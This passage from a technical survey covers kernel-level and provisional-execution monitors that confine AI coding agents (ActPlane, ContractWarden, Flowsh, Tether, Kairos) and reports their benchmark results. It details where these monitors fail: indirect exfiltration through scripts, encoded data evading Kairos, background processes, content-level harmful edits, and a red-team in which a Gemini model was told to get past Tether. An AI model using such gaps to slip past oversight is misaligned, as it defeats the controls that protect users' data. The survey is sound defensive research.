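An agent that has read a stranger's bug report has one of the three properties, so s = 1.5. Once it has also read the company's private code, it has two, so s = 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third property, whatever the budget. The properties stay with the session until the system discards the agent's context, even if the permissions have expired.

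This ceiling would block many attempts at data theft, but it would also stop the agent from pushing a repair for the reported bug in the same session. LOMAC had a similar difficulty with programs that read from the network. The company could relax the ceiling or divide the work between sessions, but either change would reduce safety or convenience. Parkinson and colleagues present a design but no experiment, so it is not yet known whether models would respond sensibly to the prices.

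### Rules that fail silently

A rule that never takes effect, like one that is too loose, causes no visible problem. In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The settings are written in JSON, so one missing comma makes a file malformed.

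A valid settings file can still fail to protect a machine. Companies can distribute the settings as files, but GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that machines that don't receive the file are not restricted. If a company lets its teams adjust the sandbox, a team's version replaces the company's entire sandbox section, so a team that includes only the line for a folder it wants to add drops every other restriction in that section. On Windows, Copilot's network host rules apply only to programs that use its proxy, and using the proxy is optional.

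Some settings fail closed, meaning the system refuses to continue when it cannot apply the rule. If an administrator mistypes the value that disables Copilot's approve-everything mode, the command-line version disables the mode anyway. The sandbox fails closed only if the administrator requests it. Otherwise, Copilot may skip a sandbox requirement from GitHub's server on a machine that can't run the sandbox. With the stricter option, GitHub blocks the model and its tools until somebody fixes the problem, which protects the machine but stops the developer's work.

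Rules can also go out of date when a project changes. If the developers replace npm with another test runner, the rule about commits will block every commit, and they will notice at once. But if a rule protects a data folder and somebody moves the data, the rule keeps guarding the old location and nobody sees an error. A validator cannot detect this because the file is still valid. Convective, a consulting firm, advises companies to keep a script that attempts forbidden actions, such as reading a protected folder, and to run it after every policy change. The script would also miss the moved data unless somebody had updated its path.

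## Rules that depend on earlier events

When an agent runs `git commit`, the kernel can enforce the rule "run the tests before committing" only if it has a record of whether the tests have passed and whether any code has changed since. Other rules depend on where data has been. Many projects keep passwords in a file called `.env`, and one of the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues studied forbids sending data from `.env` over the network. A script could read `.env`, copy part of it to a temporary file and exit, and a second program could then send the copy to a server. If the task requires access to both `.env` and the network, a sandbox that checks each operation separately would allow every step.

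### Labels that combine

Information-flow control follows data as it moves and restricts where it may go next. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. Every place that can hold data, such as a file or a variable, has a label. The relation A → B means that data labelled A may move to a place labelled B. When a program computes a value from data labelled A and data labelled B, the value gets the label A ⊕ B, the join of the two. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program combines the contents of a₁, …, aₙ and stores the result in b, the system requires

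L(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(aₙ) → L(b).

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these categories. Data that combines {medical} and {financial} records gets the label {medical, financial}, which is the join of the two labels. Data may move only to a place whose label includes all the data's categories, so a report that combines a patient's diagnosis and debts cannot go into a file labelled {medical}. These labels form a lattice. The Bell-LaPadula secrecy levels are a simple case, where the join of two levels is the higher one.

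As with those levels, a system that checks every step has also checked every chain of steps. The temporary file's label already records where its data came from, so the system does not need to search a log.

A kernel can monitor a program's reads and writes but not its internal logic, which Denning showed can also leak information. For example, a program might set b to 1 and then run "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is still 1 afterwards, anyone who reads it learns that a was not zero, although the program copied nothing. Operating systems deal with such implicit flows by treating everything a process writes after reading a secret as if it might contain the secret.

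### HiStar and Flume

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) presented a new operating system whose kernel checks labels whenever data moves between objects. The 2011 version illustrates the design with a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files but has more than 40,000 lines of code and has had security flaws before. On Linux, an attacker who controlled the scanner could make it send the files out directly or leave them in a temporary folder for the scanner's update program to send.

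On HiStar, the user's files carry a secrecy category, and the scanner must add that category to its own label before it can read them. From then on, the kernel stops the scanner from passing anything to the network or the update program. A 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner and owns the category, so it can remove the category from the result and show it to the user. The user has to trust `wrap` and a kernel of about 20,000 lines, but not the scanner.

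Earlier systems let only an administrator remove labels. In HiStar, any process can create and own a category, and owning one category gives no power over another.

Flume brought the same approach to existing Linux programs. In Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, each process p has a set Sₚ of secrecy tags, and Dₚ is the set of tags that p may both add and remove. Process p may send a message to process q if

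Sₚ − Dₚ ⊆ S_q ∪ D_q.

Suppose Bob opens a private file, tagged b, in a text editor he does not trust. The editor has S = {b} and D = {}. The network has no tags, and {b} is not a subset of {}, so the editor cannot send anything there. Bob's shell has D = {b}, so it can receive the text and display it on Bob's screen.

Krohn and colleagues adapted a wiki program of about 91,000 lines to run under Flume by changing about 1,000 lines and moving its access rules into a separate module of about 1,000 lines. The adapted wiki was 43% slower at serving pages and 34% slower at saving them, mostly because Flume's monitor was an ordinary program that carried out system calls for the processes it confined.

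### Over-labelling and the removal of labels

A process accumulates labels as it reads labelled data. *HiStar*, a set of University of Washington course questions, gives the example of a web server that takes on Alice's tag when it reads her files. If the same process then read Bob's files, it couldn't send its output to either of them until something removed a tag. The HiStar operating system's own web server avoids this by starting new processes for each connection. A coding agent is harder to divide because its usefulness depends on combining private code, bug reports and web pages in one context.

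Removing a label safely is difficult even for trusted code. `wrap` can ensure that the scan result goes only to the user's screen. But the HiStar paper says it would be hard to safely publish even one bit of that result, such as whether any file is infected, because a hijacked scanner could use that bit to reveal something else about the files. An agent's summary of a confidential document could leak more, because it contains far more than one bit.

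Like the older military systems, commercial ones relied on exemptions. Hicks, Rueda and colleagues (2007) found that commercial systems commonly exempted applications that did not fit a single level, including some essential to running the system.

HiStar and Flume also change a process's label only when the process requests it. Labels that change automatically can leak information. A process that has a secret could write to some helper processes but not others. The helpers it wrote to would lose access to the network, and an outsider could work out the secret from which helpers still responded. Krohn and Tromer argue in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that Asbestos, HiStar's predecessor, was inherently prone to such leaks. But programs such as npm and Git were not written to request label changes, so recent systems for agents change labels automatically and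 leave this kind of leak open.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event that a monitor can recognise after a finite number of steps and that nothing afterwards can put right. One example is "no sending after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states to enforce this, one before the first read and one after it, and it stops the program if the program tries to send in the second state.

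The rule about tests also needs just two states:

| State | `npm test` succeeds | A JavaScript file changes | `git commit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested (start) | change to tested | no change | refuse |
| Tested | no change | change to untested | allow |

"Update the documentation when you change the code" is not a safety property, because the agent can always do so later. An administrator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing commits after a code change until the agent has also changed the documentation.

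Schneider also showed that no such monitor can exactly enforce the absence of information flow. Whether a message reveals a password depends on what the program would have sent if the password had been different, which the monitor cannot observe. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a process that has read the password from sending anything. Better engineering can reduce over-labelling, but such a monitor cannot eliminate it without missing some leaks.

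The two-state rule also depends on a complete definition of "send". Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition has to include them all. The theory remains in use, and *Tether* (2026) cites it in describing a policy engine for agents that also tracks earlier events.

### ActPlane from rule to refusal

ActPlane applies these ideas to agents on Linux. In its rule language, the policy on `.env` might read:

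```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule env-stays-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Data from .env must stay on this machine."
```

The system enforces it as follows:

1. A compiler gives the label SECRET one bit of a 64-bit number and turns the rule into an entry in a table of fixed size. The rule's name and explanation stay outside the kernel.
2. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the table and ActPlane's engine into the kernel. The engine uses eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small, checked programs into the running kernel.
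3. The engine runs at hooks in the kernel whenever a process starts or ends, uses or deletes a file, or opens a connection.
4. When a script reads `.env`, the engine sets the SECRET bit on the script's process. If the script writes a temporary file, the file gets the bit too, as does any process that later reads the file. Each update is a bitwise OR, so a process labelled 0010 that reads a file labelled 0100 becomes 0110.
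5. When a process with the SECRET bit tries to open a connection, the engine finds the matching rule and the kernel refuses the call.
6. The kernel reports the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the explanation and writes it to a file, and the harness passes it to the model.

For the rule about commits, the engine also reads the exit code of `npm test` to check whether the tests passed. Of the 607 policies that a model translated for ActPlane, 28% used a condition on the order of events.

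ActPlane labels whole files and processes, which takes less computation than tracking individual bytes but is less precise. If the test script reads `.env` only to find out which port the database uses, it can no longer open any connection, even to the database. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which begins without labels, when too many have built up. But a task cannot remove labels that belong to inherited safety rules, so this remedy does not help with the most important rules.

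### Inherited rules

Each process tree in ActPlane belongs to a policy domain. If an agent starts a sub-agent in a new domain D, the rules for D are

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

Suppose a company has loaded the `.env` rule, and the main agent starts a sub-agent that may write only in the documentation folder. Both restrictions apply to the sub-agent. It can add rules for itself and its children but cannot remove, disable or weaken the ones it inherits.

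An agent can propose new rules while it works, and a checker inside the kernel accepts them only if they leave the inherited rules intact. The checker also rejects any new label that would satisfy an "unless" exception in an inherited rule, because an agent could define such a label to get around the rule.

Zheng and colleagues place the compiler outside the trusted computing base, arguing that a fault in it would weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems to understate the risk, because the compiler also translates the company's rules. If it mistranslated the `.env` rule, the kernel would enforce the wrong rule.

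### Blocking before and killing after

A `block` rule makes the kernel refuse an operation before it happens. The process keeps running, so the agent can try something else. A `kill` rule ends the process after the operation. Zheng and colleagues recommend `kill` for a compromised agent, which might otherwise look for another way to do the same thing.

The difference matters most when the operation cannot be undone. A `kill` rule that catches `git commit` as the program starts may stop Git before it has saved anything, but one that catches a deletion acts after the file is gone. A `notify` rule only sends the model a message.

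### The test on 190 traces

The 38 translated rules came from 15 code repositories. For each rule, a Codex agent wrote five traces, which are records of an agent at work on a real project. Two traces followed the rule, though one included an action that resembled a violation. The other three broke it through an ordinary tool call, a script the agent had written earlier, or a program that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each trace and then let the agent under test continue for up to five more steps.

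The evaluation compared ActPlane with three systems that check tool calls. One asks a language model to approve each call, another compares calls with text patterns, and the third, FIDES, tracks information-flow labels within the harness. The evaluation also tested ActPlane's engine without its explanations.

| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces handled correctly, of 76 | Correct overall |
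|---|---|---|---|
| Model approving tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden inside another program. This supports enforcement in the kernel, but the choice of traces makes the difference look larger. Two of every five traces were indirect violations, which checks on tool calls are poorly suited to detect and which are probably much rarer in everyday work.

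The ranking also depends on the proportion of traces that break a rule. If only one trace in twenty had broken a rule, then at the error rates in the table, ActPlane would have scored about 76% and the version without explanations about 95%. However, everyday work should cause fewer false alarms than these traces.

### The language-model judge

A language model judged whether each outcome was correct, and its instructions favoured systems that explain their actions. To be judged correct on a violation, a system had to intervene and make the agent aware of the problem. The agent did not have to finish its task, and a visible warning counted as a success even if the forbidden operation had gone ahead. The 75.8% is therefore not the share of traces in which ActPlane prevented a violation or left compliant work alone.

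These instructions also help to explain why the version without explanations scored low. It detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the full system's 77.2%, but the judge found that the agent had moved towards compliance after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% with explanations. An explanation helps an agent that would otherwise receive only an error code, but many of ActPlane's rules only notify the agent, and those rules have no effect without a message. This is probably also why false alarms fell from 18 to 1 when the explanations were removed, since the judge could not count warnings that nobody saw.

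In the main test, Qwen3.6-27B was both the agent under test and the judge. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with a DeepSeek model in both roles, ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%. They also reviewed the judgments the judge had flagged as doubtful and 50 chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. That suggests the judge applied its instructions consistently, but people following the same instructions would share the instructions' bias.

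For a separate test on complete coding tasks, Zheng and colleagues selected 21 of the 217 tasks in the OctoBench benchmark because the operating system could check at least one instruction in each. With ActPlane, scores rose by 9.9 points for doing what the user asked and 9.7 for implementation and testing, but only 2.8 for compliance with rules. A second agent adjusted the rules 110 times during these tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from its guidance.

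### Safety tasks and running costs

In the 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks described earlier, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. A separate program scored the final state of the workspace, so this result depends less on a model's judgment. The remaining 28 cases show the limits of what can be observed from the kernel. In some, the harm was a chat message or the text of a file. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside a service's container. The rule writer had foreseen the last kind of harm, but ActPlane had no hook on the route the agent took.

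ActPlane added little overhead in its developers' tests. With 32 rules loaded, replaying 68 tool actions took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. Individual operations slowed considerably, with opening a file taking 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules. No rule matched anything during these measurements, so they don't include the overhead of handling a violation.

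Zheng and colleagues exclude kernel compromise, substitutes such as a private Git client, file contents, side channels, and attackers who have gained the privilege to load eBPF programs.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, argues that an eBPF monitor in the kernel cannot judge on its own whether a combination of actions breaks a policy or whether an action matches what the user wanted. It therefore recommends using such a monitor only to back up checks elsewhere. ActPlane shows that the first claim is too broad, since a kernel can enforce rules about combinations of actions if those rules can be expressed as labels or an order of events. The second claim holds, because ActPlane's labels do not show whether the developer asked for a commit.

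### ContractWarden and human-authorised contracts

ContractWarden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, presented in September, enforces a much smaller set of rules and requires a person to approve them. Before a task starts, a model suggests one of three settings for each file or folder on a list, and a person makes the final choice:

| Setting | Local use | Effect on the network |
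|---|---|---|
| `allow` | permitted | none |
| `deny` | refused | none |
| `no_egress` | permitted | a process that reads the file can no longer send data out |

A developer might choose `allow` for the source code, `deny` for the private login key and `no_egress` for `.env`. The completed list is the contract. ContractWarden creates the task's process but holds it at a gate while a privileged service installs the contract in the kernel, attaches it to that process and reads it back. If any of these steps fails, the task does not start. The gate prevents untrusted code from running, even briefly, before the rules apply.

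Like ActPlane, ContractWarden uses eBPF and passes restrictions on through files and child processes. It also passes them on through pipes and local sockets, which processes use to exchange data directly. It checks network access when a process opens a connection and again each time the process sends data, because the process might read `.env` after connecting.

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 security tests, including one for that case, and ran each 30 times. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. The repetitions show that it behaves consistently, but they are not 570 different attacks. The version of ActPlane that Cui and colleagues tested fully passed 9 of the 19 tests, in one run each. Among other gaps, it did not check data sent over a connection that was already open, so the `.env` rule above would not reliably keep the file's contents on the machine. However, the tests were based on ContractWarden's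 aims and left out much of what ActPlane can do, such as enforcing rules about the order of events.

The same study measured much higher running costs than ActPlane's makers had reported:

| Extra time on three file-access workloads | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 12–13% | 33–61% |
| Physical computer | 36–62% | 137–179% |

The two sets of results are compatible because these workloads did little except use files, while Zheng and colleagues measured work with long pauses or heavy computation. An agent that searches very many small files would come closer to the higher figures. Cui and colleagues did not test either system with a real agent.

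ContractWarden relies on the person to choose well. One list per task requires far fewer decisions than a prompt for every command, but the study did not test whether people would read the list carefully or understand it. The `no_egress` setting is severe because the prototype has no list of permitted destinations and no way for a task to remove a restriction. A harness that read a restricted file could no longer contact a remote model, as under the Bell-LaPadula rules. A running process that has acquired the restriction keeps it even if an administrator later deletes the rule.

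### Approval as a way to remove labels

Flowsh, a command shell for agents (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), lets the user decide whether to allow an action that its labels would block. A secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

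To limit over-labelling, Flowsh adds only the labels of the files and web pages that a command reads, rather than of everything it could have read. It stores the labels with the files, so they persist when the agent starts a new conversation. If a command's effects satisfy the policy, Flowsh applies them without prompting the user. Otherwise, it withholds them until the user approves them.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office-style tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. But the agent's completion rate with Flowsh was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office-style tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. No attack succeeded in 19 prompt-injection cases without any approvals,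 even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

In Flowsh, a user's approval does the job that the trusted program `wrap` did in HiStar. Flowsh can warn the user that a command may send confidential data to a particular server, which is more useful than showing the text of the command. But it does not inspect how the command used the data, so the user still has to judge whether the outgoing data contains anything secret.

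## Running an action provisionally and checking its effects

ActPlane and ContractWarden decide whether to allow an operation when a program attempts it. Other systems run the command on a disposable copy of the file system, hold its network requests, and then examine what it did. This avoids having to predict a command's effects from its text, which is difficult for a command like `npm test` because the text doesn't show what the tests will do. If the effects satisfy the policy, the system commits them, meaning it applies them to the real files. Otherwise it discards the copy.

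### A disposable copy of the files

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents `try`, an open-source Linux command that runs a program provisionally. It relies on OverlayFS, a part of the kernel that shows several folders as one. The lower folder holds the real files, and the upper one starts empty. When the program changes a file, the kernel stores the new version in the upper folder. When the program deletes a file, the kernel puts a marker there that hides the original. The changes are visible to the program, but the real files stay as they were. Afterwards, `try` lists the contents of the upper folder and asks the user whether to apply all, some or none of the changes.

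One of the paper's examples is a one-line script that a language model wrote to clean up a folder. When run from certain directories, the script deletes everything the user can write to. Few people would notice this from reading the code, but `try` would list `/home` among the deletions while the directory was still intact.

Five scripts that ChatGPT wrote took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long under `try` as without it. Some very short commands took about 70 to 80 times as long, probably because setting up the copy takes longer than running the command. By default, `try` leaves the network open, so a program could send data out while its file changes wait for review. Lamprou and colleagues built `try` to catch mistakes and accidents, not malicious programs that attempt to evade it.

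*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system for agents in which the user reviews an agent's changes, and only the user can then apply them, discard them or leave them for later. The review would be worthless if the agent could approve its own changes.

### Transactions and speculation

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. In speculative execution, a related technique, a computer does work before it is clear whether the result will be needed, and discards the result if it isn't.

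To save time, some agent harnesses guess the next tool call while the model is still writing and run it in a copy. *AOSpec* (2026) keeps the result only if the model then asks for the same action and the files have not changed since the copy was made. *TomasuLLM* (2026) instead traces which files the command read and checks that they are still current. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) lets an agent try several repairs side by side, each in its own copy. The first copy to commit is kept, and the others become invalid.

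A security system needs similar checks. If a user approves a list of changes an hour after the command ran, another program may have edited the same files since, and applying the changes could overwrite those edits.

### Monitors that can hold an action back

The monitors in Schneider's theory can only stop a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a monitor could enforce if it could also suppress individual actions and insert new ones. They required that all behavior visible to the outside world obey the policy (soundness) and that the monitor not change the meaning of a run that already obeys it (transparency).

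In one example, anyone who takes n apples from a market must pay for n apples, in either order. When a customer takes the apples first, the monitor holds back that action. If the customer pays next, the monitor releases both actions together. If the customer does anything else, the monitor issues a warning and the apples stay where they were.

The same method works for any policy that a computer can check on a single finite run. The monitor suppresses actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then inserts the ones it has held. If the full sequence does not obey the policy, only the longest initial part that does takes effect. An administrator could use this to enforce "update the documentation when you change the code", which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce exactly. The monitor would hold the code changes until the agent had changed the documentation too.

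The extra power depends on being able to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must output each action of an acceptable run before examining the next. If the program may perform any actions in any order, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. They note that interactive programs often need this stricter kind of monitor, because an action has to return a value before the program can continue. These monitors cannot enforce the absence of information flow either.

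### Tether: from system calls to actions

Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities presented in November 2026, uses a policy to decide which effects to apply. It handles each command as follows:

1. Tether runs the command on an overlay, as `try` does, and records its system calls.
2. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
3. A component called Isolate translates the recorded calls into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, such as reading, copying, uploading and gaining administrator rights.
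4. A monitor checks these actions against the policy and updates a set of labels.
5. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy forwards a held request as soon as the policy allows everything up to that point. If a command sends a permitted request and then tries to change a protected file, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot recall the request.

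Isolate cannot track what a program does with data in its own memory, so it makes conservative assumptions. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the first file as copied into the second, even if the files have nothing in common. If a command reads a file and prints something, Isolate treats the file's contents as having reached the model.

The monitor's state is S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of the agent's context, P is its privilege (user or administrator), and σ(r) is the label of the contents of a file or network address r. The labels form a lattice, and ⊕ is the join, as in Denning's model. Three of the rules for updating the state are:

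| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads r | T becomes T ⊕ σ(r) |
| The agent writes to r from its context | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊕ T |
| A command copies file a to file b | σ(b) becomes σ(a) ⊕ loc(b) |

Here loc(b) is a label for the folder that contains b. Copying leaves T unchanged, so an agent can move a confidential file without becoming restricted, as long as the contents never reach the model.

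### The same upload, allowed and then denied

In the example that *Tether* uses, a company's inventory is in the file `data/servers.csv`, which has the label Sensitive. The agent also keeps a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, with the label Public. The policy lets the agent upload a file to GitHub only if the file's label is Public. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
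|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command text could not distinguish them. The result would be the same if the agent first copied the inventory to a temporary file, because each copy keeps the label. The agent could still upload a file it had copied from a public template.

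OpenShell's fixed lists would allow both uploads. Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon, can refer to earlier events but does not attach labels to files, so its rules need a separate pattern for one copy, two copies and so on. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the inventory was read, but it would also block the copy of the public template.

### What the proofs establish

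Tether's policy language is built into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. Some proofs apply to every policy, including proofs that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial and that a denied action never changes the labels.

Others concern the 24-rule policy from the researchers' tests, for which they proved seven guarantees that hold for every starting state and for allowed sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without any. The levels are Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, so the main step is to show that T never rises above Sensitive. Suppose this holds before some action. T can change only when the agent reads a file or receives data from the network, and the policy denies both if the source's label is above Sensitive.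 The new value, T ⊕ σ(r), is then the join of two labels that are at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive too. By induction, this holds however long the agent works. A language model drafted the proofs, but this does not weaken them because Lean checks every step.

However, the proofs cover abstract actions, not the system calls an agent makes. If Isolate misses one way of copying the inventory into the report, the report keeps its Public label and the monitor allows the upload, even though the theorems still hold. The researchers therefore tested Isolate on randomly generated chains of file operations, carrying out each step in one of many possible ways and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones.

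Tether's designers also told a Gemini model to get past it in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they repaired the gaps it revealed. One gap involved hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Another model filtered out actions outside Tether's stated scope, so the final 0% covers only the kinds of action the designers had planned for. Tether's guarantees also depend on the tracer, the overlay, the proxy and the host's kernel.

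### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, which has software engineering tasks in copies of production systems. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks commands, both with its usual instructions and with Tether's policy added.

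| Benchmark and monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | | |
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | | |
| Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

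Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and wrongly blocked a third as many harmless runs. But auto mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, such as a change to the system's list of accounts made by a package installation. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files along with all the others. The remaining seven were connections to hosts not named in the task.

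The error rate could be higher in practice, because the researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces. Even the 4.7% average over both benchmarks would be a burden where attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would wrongly block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

### The runs outside Tether's scope

The perfect score covers only runs whose actions all took place in the foreground and were of kinds Tether can trace and model. The researchers first excluded runs they could not replay, for instance because the outside services were too hard to imitate. *Tether* does not give the total number of runs excluded, so the share of all the benchmarks' attacks that Tether would stop is unknown.

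The paper reports that, among runs that could be replayed but were out of scope, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena could be judged only by understanding the content of the agent's work. For example, an agent that adds a harmful line to a source file it is supposed to edit performs the same abstract action as one that repairs a bug. Tether can't detect the harmful edit, and neither can any other monitor that relies only on which files and connections a program uses.

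Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether does not track activity inside them, but it can block them altogether. The test script from the earlier examples connects to a local database, so this stricter policy would block it. The false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% do not account for this blocking. On both benchmarks, some of the excluded runs belong to neither group.

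Tether also blocks two other ways of moving data that its tracer cannot follow: shared memory and io_uring, a fast Linux input-output interface. Its proxy decrypts web traffic only for the imitation services in the tests. In ordinary use, another proxy would have to decrypt the traffic before Tether could examine a request's contents. The tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and the researchers suggest replacing it with a faster one, such as an eBPF program.

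### Kairos: waiting for more evidence

Tether settles each command before the agent starts the next one, but sometimes the evidence arrives later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. One step in the guide is to install a Git hook that runs before each commit. Many projects use hooks, so refusing every one would disrupt ordinary work. But this hook contains code that steals the developer's login key.

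The Kairos system keeps the hook in an overlay and lets the agent continue. When the agent runs `git commit`, the hook tries to send the key out and the policy blocks the connection. Kairos treats this as evidence against the hook and discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

The whole agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the monitor runs outside. Kairos works with agents whose code nobody can inspect or change, because file changes in the project and network requests must pass the monitor whichever program makes them. For each effect, the monitor has three options:

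- It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the destination, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
- It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a language model in the tests.

The oracle cannot release anything that a rule has blocked. Kairos can keep only one batch of deferred work open at a time. The oracle must settle the batch by the end of the task, or earlier if the agent attempts another effect that Kairos would have to hold. If the oracle rejects the batch, Kairos discards the staged changes and reports to the agent which effects did not happen.

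| | Tether | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | The effects of one command | The agent's work from the first deferred effect onwards |
| When it applies file changes | When the command has finished and the policy allows it | At once if the policy allows it and nothing is pending, otherwise when the oracle approves |
| How it follows data | Labels based on system calls | Comparison of the values that enter and leave the virtual machine |
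| Security tests | Replayed commands in Linux environments | Simulated tools |

Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes. Calls to the oracle raised token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 82.7% without Kairos. When the monitor refused every action it would otherwise have deferred, about as many attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The policy therefore prevented most of the attacks, while the oracle let the agent complete enough tasks to be usable. When an attacker rewrote the injections to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded,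 compared with 52.4% without a defence.

These figures come from a test of how Kairos makes decisions, not of how well its virtual machine confines an agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy also specified which tools were reversible and which part of each call named the destination. In real use, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests, which are harder to interpret.

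Kairos also recognises data by comparing text, so the comparison fails if an agent encodes a value before sending it. When Hempel and colleagues assess these decisions, they therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise data. If the agent does so, Kairos guarantees only that each effect goes through the monitor and waits for its decision.

### Effects that cannot wait or be undone

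Kairos treats an effect according to how long it can wait:

| Effect | What Kairos does while the decision is open |
|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a project file | Makes the change in the overlay |
| Sending a request whose reply the agent does not need yet | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | Makes the agent wait, and decides before sending |

A program that fetches a web page usually needs the contents to continue. The monitor cannot supply them without sending the request, so it cannot observe beforehand what the program would do with them. It has to decide whether to send the request based on the evidence so far, as an ordinary monitor does. The request can also leak data, because the web address can contain a stolen password. Kairos therefore searches outgoing requests, including the address, for sensitive text.

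A stand-in reply works only as long as no later step depends on its details. For example, an agent might file a bug report on a server and then have to mention the report's number in the source code, but only the server can assign that number. In AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was holding. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, although successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 1.7% with Kairos.

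After a request has gone out, some systems can compensate with a second action, such as refunding a payment. This does not help with a stolen password or an email that somebody has already read. Systems that run actions speculatively to save time have the same limit. *AOSpec* excludes effects outside the file system, and *TomasuLLM* stops speculating when a command reaches outside the processes it traces. Provisional execution therefore suits coding agents, which do much of their work on files, better than assistants that send mail and book appointments.

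Discarding a copy also does not remove what the agent has read from its context, and Kairos cannot reset the context of an agent that it treats as a black box. Kairos also allows all traffic to the model's provider, so a confidential file that the agent read may have left the machine before the oracle rejects the work.

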